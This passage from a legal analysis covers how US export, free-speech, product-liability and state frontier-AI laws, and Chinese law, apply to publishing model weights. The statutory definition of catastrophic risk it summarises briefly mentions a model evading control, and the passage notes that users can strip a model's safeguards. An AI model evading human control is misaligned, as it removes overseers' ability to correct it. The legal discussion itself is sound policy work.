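The government asked for a rehearing, and on 30 September 1999, less than five months after the opinion was issued, the Ninth Circuit granted one before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules first. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the trial judge ruled that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department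 of Justice*. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) explains that she relied on the government's promises not to enforce several parts of the rules. For example, a government lawyer had assured her that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm.

People still cite *Bernstein* to argue that code is speech. Lawyers can use its reasoning, but the withdrawn opinion binds no court, not even those in California, where many AI developers are based.

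### What Junger decided

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The US Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export an electronic version if it included controlled software. He lost in the trial court, which thought the code's function outweighed its expressive side.

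In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They said a court should consider the code's function later, when it decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict the code.

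The court in *Junger* did not strike down the export rules. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the government must show that the harms are real and that the restriction would reduce them. They sent the case back for the trial court to examine the new rules. According to Junger's account, reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he then settled to avoid risking his victory on appeal.

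*Junger* is still good law in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, the states the Sixth Circuit covers. It requires much stronger evidence from the government than Richey did in *Karn*, where he deferred to the President. In a dispute over weights, if foreign developers already offered equally capable models for free, a court following *Junger* could ask what a ban on an American upload would achieve, while a court following *Karn* would leave that question to the President.

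### Notice instead of a licence

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes them as the result of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, and as a victory in the industry's eyes. Anyone could now post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. The rules also protected people from liability for unknown downloaders, because posting code where anyone could get it did not by itself show that the author knew of a forbidden export.

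Commerce has since relaxed the rule several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2000 | People may also export compiled programs without a licence if the source code is public and the program is free |
| January 2011 | Published compiled programs leave the export regulations altogether if their source code meets the public-availability rules |
| September 2016 | Published source code also leaves the regulations once its author has given notice, under what is now section 742.15(b) |
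| March 2021 | Authors need to give notice only for "non-standard cryptography" |

Non-standard cryptography means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and that nobody has otherwise published. Suppose a programmer in Denver writes a messaging app that uses a standard cipher and posts the source code and the finished app. She needs no licence and no longer has to notify anyone. If she invents a new cipher for the app, she must email the link to the Bureau of Industry and Security and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency, and notify them again if she changes how the encryption works.

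The rule is stricter for compiled encryption code, which is usually exempt only if its source code has been published. If the programmer posts the finished app but keeps its source code secret, the app can remain subject to the export regulations even though anyone can download it. A separate mass-market rule exempts many consumer products, but it may not cover a specialised program.

### The international rule and the EU

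The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an agreement among 42 states that maintains common lists of arms and of goods with both civil and military uses. It is not a binding treaty, so each member puts the lists into its own law. The lists' General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain", and their General Software Note does the same for software. Both notes use a definition of that phrase that depends on whether people may freely pass the material on, and British law repeats it.

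The General Software Note does not distinguish between source code and compiled code, and it does not require notice. The United States went further than the common rule by keeping published encryption software under export controls. Lawyers may disagree over whether weights are software or technology, but the notes exempt public-domain material in either case.

The EU applies these notes through Regulation 2021/821, its law on dual-use exports. Article 2 defines "export" to include sending software or technology outside the EU electronically or making it available electronically to people there. A developer in Paris who uploads weights to a public hub therefore exports them, even if nobody outside the EU downloads them. The developer needs a licence only if the weights match an entry on the EU's control list and the public-domain notes do not exempt them.

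The notes restrict only the list. Article 4 has a rule like Britain's for unlisted items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, and it does not repeat the public-domain exemption. An authority could try to use Article 4 to stop an upload, although, as in Britain, the rule is better suited to a private shipment.

### Do weights resemble source code or compiled code?

A programmer can read Snuffle's source code and see how it works, but nobody can do that with a file of weights, which is one reason to compare weights to compiled code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly work as instructions for a machine.

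Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a California bill that the governor later vetoed, argues that model weights seem to fail both parts of the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct. The test asks whether someone intends to convey a particular message and whether the audience is likely to understand it. No human writes the weights, and experts needed months and large computing resources even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

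The comparison with compiled code is imperfect, though. A compiler translates readable source code that a person wrote, but weights have no readable original. The training code describes how the developer produced them, but it does not contain what the model learned. People also modify a model by changing the weights themselves, whereas programmers normally change a program's source code and compile it again.

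A developer could try to present the kind of evidence that helped Bernstein. The Ninth Circuit relied on statements from cryptographers about how they use source code, including to let others test their work. Machine-learning researchers could testify that they publish weights so that others can check their results, compare models and study how they work. This is a reasonable argument for a small model released with a paper, but the researchers express their ideas mostly in the paper and the code. The weights are closer to a cell line that a biologist sends to another laboratory, which is useful to science as an object of study rather than as a statement about it.

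Other arguments start from what language models produce. A second essay in Lawfare argues that the models themselves are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, and that restrictions on them should therefore face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. Even if he is right, restricting weights does not automatically restrict speech, because a user could get similar answers through an API. It would be different if the government banned a model because it disliked the model's political answers. The 2024 essay agrees that a law against AI systems criticising the government would be unconstitutional.

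Even if a court compared weights to compiled code, it could give them some First Amendment protection and still allow a control aimed at a dangerous capability. The Second Circuit took a similar approach to software in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where a magazine had posted a program, in both source and object code, that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court held that a program can be speech even if people need a computer to use it, but it upheld an order to take the program down because the law was aimed at what the program did.

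### The gun-file cases

The closest later test involved files for 3D-printed guns, which people mostly load into a machine rather than read. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted files for a mostly plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days, the State Department told the group to remove the files while it decided whether they needed an export licence. By then people had downloaded them many thousands of times.

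Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for an order allowing it to post the files during the case. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that files posted under a temporary order would stay online permanently, even if the government later won. The dissenting judge considered the ban a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which courts treat with particular suspicion.

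The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow the files. Several states then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the change on administrative law grounds. When the government moved the files to Commerce's control in 2020, with the special rule for files posted online, the states sued again. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision. After six years, the export litigation had produced no final ruling on free speech.

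In 2023 a federal trial judge dismissed a free-speech challenge to a New Jersey law that bans people from distributing files for 3D-printing guns to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The judge treated the files as functional instructions for a printer. A government defending a control on model weights would cite that ruling, although it does not bind other courts. Gun files also have a narrower purpose than general-purpose weights, because someone who downloads one probably wants a gun, while a language model has many ordinary uses, such as translation.

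The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about temporary orders may be the part of this litigation that helps the government most. A developer who sues over a ban on uploading weights would also want permission to publish them during the case. A judge could refuse that permission even if the developer had a good chance of winning the case, because published weights are as hard to take back as gun files.

### Safeguards for a licensing system

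In October 2026, Vagle proposed that any licensing system should protect free speech, without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the safeguards would give the system a better chance of surviving a legal challenge if courts decide that weights are speech, and would still have protected developers from arbitrary refusals and delays if courts decide they aren't.

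The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is a useful guide to what such safeguards could include. The judges took three requirements from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case of 1965 about film censorship:

- officials must decide within a short, fixed period;
- the applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court;
- the government must go to court to stop publication, and must prove its case there.

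Judges disagree on whether the government always has to start the court case itself. The licensing law should also state clearly when officials may refuse a license, because a court cannot usefully review a decision that has no standard. "Contrary to national security" would be too vague. For model weights, one standard could be a measured ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

Current export law would do badly on this test. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for judicial review, although people can still bring constitutional claims. If Commerce used a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026 to stop an upload, the ban would take effect immediately, and it is unclear how the developer could challenge it in court. If weights are speech, such a letter would have much the same defects that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption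 export rules in 1999.

The government could also argue that a particular release is too dangerous to allow. Courts have accepted that prior restraints may be lawful when publication would directly and immediately imperil national security, but the government did not make that argument in *Bernstein*. The argument would be hard to make for a general-purpose model that might one day help an unknown user cause harm, but easier for a model that tests had shown could reliably guide a novice through building a weapon.

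### Would the encryption compromise work for weights?

American developers of general-purpose weights are already in a better position than encryption developers were in 2000. Under the ordinary "published" exclusion, they may publish without getting a licence or notifying anyone. Copying the encryption compromise would therefore add a duty to notify.

A developer could easily meet that duty by emailing the Bureau a link to the repository, and officials could then download the weights and test them. But notice at the moment of posting would come too late to prevent harm. If the government wanted time to test a model first, it would have to require notice weeks in advance. An advance-notice rule would work much like a licence if officials could extend the waiting period whenever they liked.

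A notification rule for AI models would need a threshold for altered versions. Developers who published encryption code once had to notify the government whenever they changed the cryptography, and even government lawyers did not want that rule applied to every small change. Model hubs host many fine-tuned and compressed copies, and notices about most of them would be useless. Limiting the rule to the original developer and to very large modifications would be more practical, although it might not cover someone who cheaply removes a model's refusals.

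The condition for compiled code would be a poor fit for model weights. If weights were treated like compiled code, developers might have to publish the equivalent of source code before the weights fell outside the regulations. That could mean publishing the training code and data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

Another reason the United States dropped licences was that its controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it. By 2000, foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics, and banks and online shops needed it to protect their customers. Model weights are harder to reproduce, because a foreign group that knows how a model works still needs the chips, data and money to train it. The encryption precedent is therefore weaker for a model well ahead of anything already published.

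Printing weights in books would not get around a control on them either. Snuffle fitted on four pages, and volunteers could scan PGP from the printed page. A model with 7 billion weights, printed at 1,000 numbers to a page, would fill 7 million pages.

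## When does US domestic law treat a free release as a deployment or a product?

US federal law has no general equivalent of "placing on the market", so the effect of a free release depends on which statute or state law applies. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers who "deploy" very large models. A free public download meets their definitions of deployment, but their thresholds exclude most developers of open weights. Courts have begun to treat AI apps as products for liability purposes, but weights given away on their own are a harder case. The government can restrict American companies that host or use foreign weights much more easily than it can stop people from downloading them.

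### Federal triggers

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company can "distribute in commerce" without selling anything. But a consumer product must be an "article", and it is unclear whether a file of weights is one. British product law raises much the same difficulty.

Whether a model is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends. A developer who publishes weights as a tool for finding tumours in scans could be distributing a medical device, even if the weights are free. A general-purpose model that can describe a scan usually isn't a device unless its developer promotes it for diagnosis.

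The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A company could breach that rule by falsely advertising its free model as safe for children, but uploading the weights does not by itself breach it.

### What "deploy" means in three states

The state laws on very large models come closest to a general rule on releases. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as giving outsiders access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words.

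A public download clearly meets this definition. People who download weights can use, copy and modify them, whereas API customers can normally only use the model. The definition does not require a commercial activity, a market or a first supply, so it avoids most of the questions that arise under the EU's AI Act. For example, a charity that publishes a large enough model deploys it just as a company does.

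New York's original definition was broader. The earlier State Senate text covered a developer's own use of a model, as well as making the model "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". The word "foreseeably" might have let the state argue that a developer with poor security had deployed weights that someone later stole. That argument is harder under the amended definition because it requires the developer to make the model available.

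All three states exclude access that a developer gives mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model. Sending unfinished weights to a few testers is therefore not a deployment. Illinois also excludes access for the primary purpose of "researching" the model. A developer who published weights under a research-only licence could try to use this exclusion, and would be more likely to succeed than under the EU's stricter "sole purpose" test. The argument would be much weaker for weights under the Apache licence.

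### Which developers are large enough?

These laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a big technology company can qualify.

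The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the compute threshold. A model of the same size would have to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and Meta used 15.6 trillion. Meta easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but revenue matters only once a developer has trained a frontier model.

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Suppose a company downloads weights that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds another 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and this company used only 2 × 10^25. It is probably not a frontier developer in those states, and neither is the original developer, whose own model was below the threshold. The frontier model could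 therefore have no frontier developer in either state. Illinois's definition leaves out those words, so the company's position is less certain there.

These laws pose little risk to ordinary users of open weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

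### What must a developer publish before release?

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the involvement of outside evaluators.

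A model card can contain all this. But the statutes require publication on the developer's own website, so a card that exists only on a model hub may not be enough. Linking to it prominently from the developer's site would be an easy precaution.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and use the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or evading control.

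The states' definition excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's free open-weight model already gives the same dangerous answer.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
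| Statement to file with the state (large developers) | None | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit (large developers) | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

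New York's governor signed the RAISE Act amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois law's duties begin only in 2028. Its clause on transparency reports sets no later start date, so developers will probably have to publish those reports from January 2027.

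The penalties in the table's last row apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that published a frontier model without a transparency report would break all three laws, but none of them sets a fine for it.

As under the EU's rules, a developer of public weights may learn of an incident only from others. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which gives such a developer some protection. The laws require developers to report incidents involving their own models, but do not specify whether these include models that others have fine-tuned. The duty to protect weights against theft is easier to apply, because it covers only "unreleased" weights.

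### Developers in other states and countries

New York's law applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a developer in Paris lets anyone in the world download a frontier model, New York would probably treat the model as deployed there. The word "operating" may cover more cases. If the developer excluded New Yorkers but a bank in Manhattan ran a copy anyway, the model would still be operating in the state.

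The filing duty is narrower because it depends on what the developer does. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement on file listing its owners, addresses and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the developer's unpaid share of the regulator's costs. A company with over $500 million in revenue could afford that, but the publicity might deter it.

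California's law has no clause on territory. Courts there presume that state statutes do not govern conduct entirely outside the state, but offering downloads to Californians is not entirely outside it. The state would also have to show that its courts have jurisdiction over the developer. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states let a Californian sue a Canadian company over tracking software on his phone, even though the company had not singled out California. That ruling helps the state against a developer with many Californian users, but the facts differ because people who download weights start the transfer themselves.

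Whether a state can collect a penalty from a foreign developer depends largely on the developer's ties to the United States. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has American business that a state could pursue. A Chinese laboratory with no US assets or customers could ignore the fine, and its weights would remain online.

### Is a free model a product?

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, many of which follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things can also qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Model weights could therefore fit this definition more easily than the British definition of goods.

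Courts have long treated tools, but not ideas, as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be one. A developer could compare a chatbot's bad advice to the mushroom book, but weights that steer a machine are closer to the charts.

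*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied a similar distinction to AI. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not those about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had helped to integrate its models into the app. The parties later agreed to settle, so the ruling is only an early decision on whether the claims could proceed. The case concerned a finished app, and nobody had published the model's weights.

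These rules can apply to a product even if it is free. The Restatement covers anyone in the business of selling "or otherwise distributing" products, which includes providing them in a commercial transaction other than a sale, the usual example being a free sample. Free weights from a company that sells API access look much like a sample, since they attract customers to the paid service. A student who uploads a model has a good defence because they are not in that business. Universities and non-profits fall between the two, as they do in Europe.

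An injured person can also sue for negligence, which requires neither a product nor a commercial supplier. But the person must prove that the developer was careless, and often that it owed a duty to strangers.

If the Milan firm's kitchen robot scalds someone in Ohio, the robot is plainly a product and the firm is the obvious defendant. Under the Restatement, the Lyon laboratory would be liable as a component supplier if the weights themselves were defective, or if the laboratory took a substantial part in integrating them and the integration made the robot defective. A laboratory that only uploaded the files took no part in the integration, which is the main difference from the allegations against Google. Developers of open weights therefore have a reason to be careful about offering hands-on engineering help to companies that build risky products.

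### Bills and statutes on liability

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" covers people who fine-tune open weights. They can still argue that they were not careless or that someone else caused the harm.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It would settle much of the argument over whether apps are products. But a court would still have to decide whether model weights count as a "system" without the software that runs them, a question the EU AI Act also raises.

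By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, proposed to protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also have met the publication conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. This protection would be valuable to developers of open weights, who cannot prevent misuse after release but can easily publish documents beforehand. Illinois signed a different measure in July, which contains no such protection. Its duties are additional to those under other laws, so publishing a report does not protect a developer from a lawsuit.

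### Could the government keep Chinese weights out?

US export controls do not cover downloads into the United States, so the US government would need other powers to keep Chinese weights out. In July 2026, American companies disagreed over whether to restrict those models, and Anthropic's position differed from that of the industry statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

Ordinary import law is poorly suited to regulating downloadable weights. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company received digital models of patients' teeth from Pakistan and used them to make dental aligners in Texas. A federal appeals court held that the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, had no power over the files, because "articles" in its statute means material things. The British judge in *Getty* interpreted the same word in a copyright statute to include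 intangible things.

A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a more suitable power. The department can prohibit transactions in information technology designed or supplied by a company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China, if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Under its rules, transactions include acquiring, installing and using software, and hosting apps for consumers to download.

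The department used this power in June 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It banned new sales and updates, but people who already had the software could keep using it without penalty. The ban was effective because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Weights keep working indefinitely, so a similar order against a Chinese model would have much less effect on people who already had a copy.

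A 2025 rule on connected cars bans certain Chinese and Russian vehicle software but generally exempts open-source software whose complete source code is available to everyone. If the Commerce Department copied that exemption into a rule on AI, Chinese developers would argue that their weights qualified. Commerce could answer that weights are not human-readable source code and that few developers publish their training data.

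The security argument also differs between weights and apps. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it relied on the data the app could collect about Americans. A Chinese chatbot app raises a similar concern, because users' questions may go to servers in China. But if a hospital in Chicago runs Chinese weights on its own computers, the developer receives no data unless other software sends it. A ban on the weights would need another justification, such as hidden faults in the code the model writes or dependence on Chinese suppliers, and those risks are plausible but harder to demonstrate.

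The Berman Amendment could also limit a ban, because the 2019 order rests partly on the emergency powers that the amendment restricts. Congress could avoid that problem by passing a separate law, although the First Amendment would still apply. In January 2025, Senator Hawley proposed a bill that would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China.

### What a ban could and could not reach

Government purchasing is the easiest place to start, because an agency can refuse software without regulating anyone else. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025. A purchasing rule can also require contractors to disclose the models they use, which would affect many companies that never sell a model to the government.

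A wider ban could cover American companies that run Chinese weights in their products, cloud providers that offer the weights to customers, and hubs that host the files. These companies are few enough to supervise, have assets in the US and would mostly obey. A hub could remove the official repositories within hours.

It would affect individuals much less. They could download the same files from a hub abroad or copy them from a friend, and the government could find out only by searching their computers or monitoring their connections.

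Altered models would be the hardest to deal with. Suppose an American company fine-tunes Chinese weights and uploads the result under a new name. If the ban covers only models that a Chinese company developed, the American company will argue that the new model is its own. If the ban covers everything descended from Chinese weights, officials need a way to trace models through fine-tuning, merging and distillation. They can often detect a lightly tuned copy by comparing the weights, but a distilled model contains no copied weights.

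### The federal proposals of late 2026

Three bills in Congress would regulate the most advanced models at the federal level, but none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Check before release | Who evaluates |
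|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government tests and binding standards, before internal or external deployment | Government staff inside the companies |

For open weights, the timing of the check matters more than who carries it out. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get permission before uploading a model that the bill covers. Current export rules require no such licence for published weights, and the requirement would invite the free-speech challenges that encryption licensing met in the 1990s. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend in court, but a developer could release a model that met no federal safety standard unless the government blocked the release in time.

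Members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that this power would begin almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until those measures begin, an emergency order could prevent an upload only if officials knew about the danger beforehand.

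The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could matter more to open-weight developers than the testing rules, because a claimant might not have to prove that weights are a product. The effect would depend largely on whether developers remained liable after someone else removed a model's safeguards. If they did, few companies would risk publishing their most capable weights, but if any modification ended their liability, the rule would not cover one of the most predictable kinds of misuse.

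All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Federal drafters have also borrowed from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require a transparency report before or when "deploying" a model, much as the state laws do. If Congress also adopted the states' definition of "deploying", a free upload would count as a deployment nationwide.

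A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would be the hardest to reconcile with open weights. The bill, announced in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A developer can do that on its own servers but not on other people's computers. If the duty extended to every copy, it would effectively ban publishing the weights of those systems. California's vetoed 2024 bill avoided this by limiting its shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled.

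## How does Chinese law treat the release of weights at home and abroad?

A developer that publishes weights in China but does not run the model for the public is probably not providing a "generative AI service". The main domestic duties fall on whoever runs the model. Since 16 October 2026, exporters have had to register certain AI technologies with the Commerce Ministry before sending them abroad, and at least two Chinese developers have registered open releases. A draft published the same day would also require a licence to publish the weights of the largest new models, although the ministry says it would grant these licences almost automatically.

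### Is a file of weights a service?

The Interim Measures on generative AI cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. This exclusion is wider than the EU's research exclusion because it depends on who can use the service, not on why the developer built the model. A bank that runs downloaded weights only for its own staff is outside the measures, even though its purpose is commercial.

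Article 22 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI services defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide these services, including through programming interfaces and similar means. It does not mention downloadable files. The April 2023 draft also covered people who supported others in generating content themselves, which describes a release of weights quite well, but the final version omitted this wording.

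Providers can also meet many of the duties only if they control a running system. They must sign agreements with their registered users, keep the service stable, and stop the model from generating illegal content once they discover it. Someone who has only published a file cannot do these things on other people's computers. The phrase "similar means" leaves regulators some room to disagree, but the rest of the measures would be hard to apply to a bare upload.

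Many developers also run a chatbot or a demonstration page for the same model. They are providers of that service and must follow the measures for it, but their separate upload of the weights still does not count as a service.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, come closer to regulating the supply of a model. They cover AI-generated media in online services and apply to both those services and their "technical supporters". Under Article 15, both must carry out a security assessment if they provide models, templates or other tools that can generate or edit faces or voices. A developer who uploads a free voice-cloning model to a Chinese hub and helps apps adopt it could therefore have to carry out an assessment. The developer could more easily argue that the rules don't apply if they had no contact with any Chinese service.

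### Who files when another company runs the model?

Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly to include most public chatbots and also require a separate filing for the generative AI service itself. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed that filing with the Cyberspace Administration. During 2024, another 105 applications completed a simpler registration with local offices because they directly used a model that someone else had already filed.

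Suppose Alibaba publishes the weights of a Qwen model, and a travel company in Chengdu uses them to run a public travel assistant. The travel company provides the service, so it has to file. If it had used Alibaba's filed service through an API, the simpler registration would probably have been enough. Registration also covers direct use of a filed model by other means, so the company could argue that running the unaltered weights qualifies. That argument is weaker if the company fine-tunes the weights, because the model it runs is then no longer the one Alibaba filed.

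In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document under which a provider that builds on another organisation's foundation model must choose one that has been filed. On its face, this ruled out Llama 3.1 as the basis of a public chatbot in China unless Meta filed it. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the same subject that is recommended but not mandatory, took effect in November 2025 and appears to omit this requirement.

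Building on an unfiled model remains risky because the company that files is responsible for the whole service. Under the 2024 document, it must test the model on at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. A company can run these tests on any weights it has downloaded, but it will find it much harder to show that the original training data was lawful, because most developers of open weights do not publish it.

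### Labels, products and general AI law

Since 1 September 2025, services that generate content have had to label it, with information in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and, where the rules require one, a label that people can see or hear. This duty falls on the Chengdu company, not on Alibaba. However, the labelling rules also forbid anyone to provide tools or services for maliciously removing, altering or hiding the labels. A person who uploads weights trained to strip labels could break that rule without running any service.

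Chinese law also has a rough counterpart to "placing on the market". Under the Product Quality Law, a producer is not liable for a defective product that it has not "put into circulation". But the law defines products as things processed or manufactured for sale, which fits free weights poorly. A company that sells a robot containing the weights could not avoid liability on the ground that the weights were free.

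Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the law's first provision on AI. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The provision does not mention open source and places no specific duty on people who publish weights. An older part of the law requires providers of network products to fix security flaws and tell users about them. To apply this duty to weights, a regulator would first have to show that they are a network product, much as European regulators would have to show that they are software.

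China has discussed a general AI law for several years. The best-known text is the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, written by a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui. Its 2024 version would reduce or remove liability for people who give AI away as open source, if they can show that they have proper safety management. The academy wrote the text as independent research, and no legislature had commissioned it (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*), so a developer cannot rely on its exemption.

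### Two systems of export control

China controls technology exports through two parallel systems. According to Trivium China (2026), a policy research company, the better known is the dual-use system under the Export Control Law of 2020, which Beijing has used in trade disputes with the United States. The other has operated since 2001 and covers civilian technologies listed in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export.

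| | Dual-use controls | Technology catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Export Control Law (2020) and dual-use regulations (2024) | Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology imports and exports (2001) |
| Meaning of "export" | Moving an item abroad, or a Chinese person or organisation providing it to a foreign one | Moving technology abroad through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation |
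| General-purpose weights | No entry written for them | Entry proposed in October 2026 |
| Public information | No general exemption in the law, but some individual controls contain one | The proposed AI entries leave out technology that is already public |

The Export Control Law covers goods, technology and services, including technical data, so weights could be covered without counting as software. The dual-use regulations also treat gifts as exports. As in Britain, a specialised military model could match an existing control-list entry, and a similar rule covers unlisted items that may be used for weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Ministry can also place unlisted items under temporary control for up to two years, which lets it respond quickly to a model that concerns it.

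Unlike American, British and EU export rules, the law has no general exemption for public information. The ministry can still add one to a particular control. Its October 2025 announcement on rare-earth technology, which it later suspended, exempted technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and information needed for ordinary patent applications.

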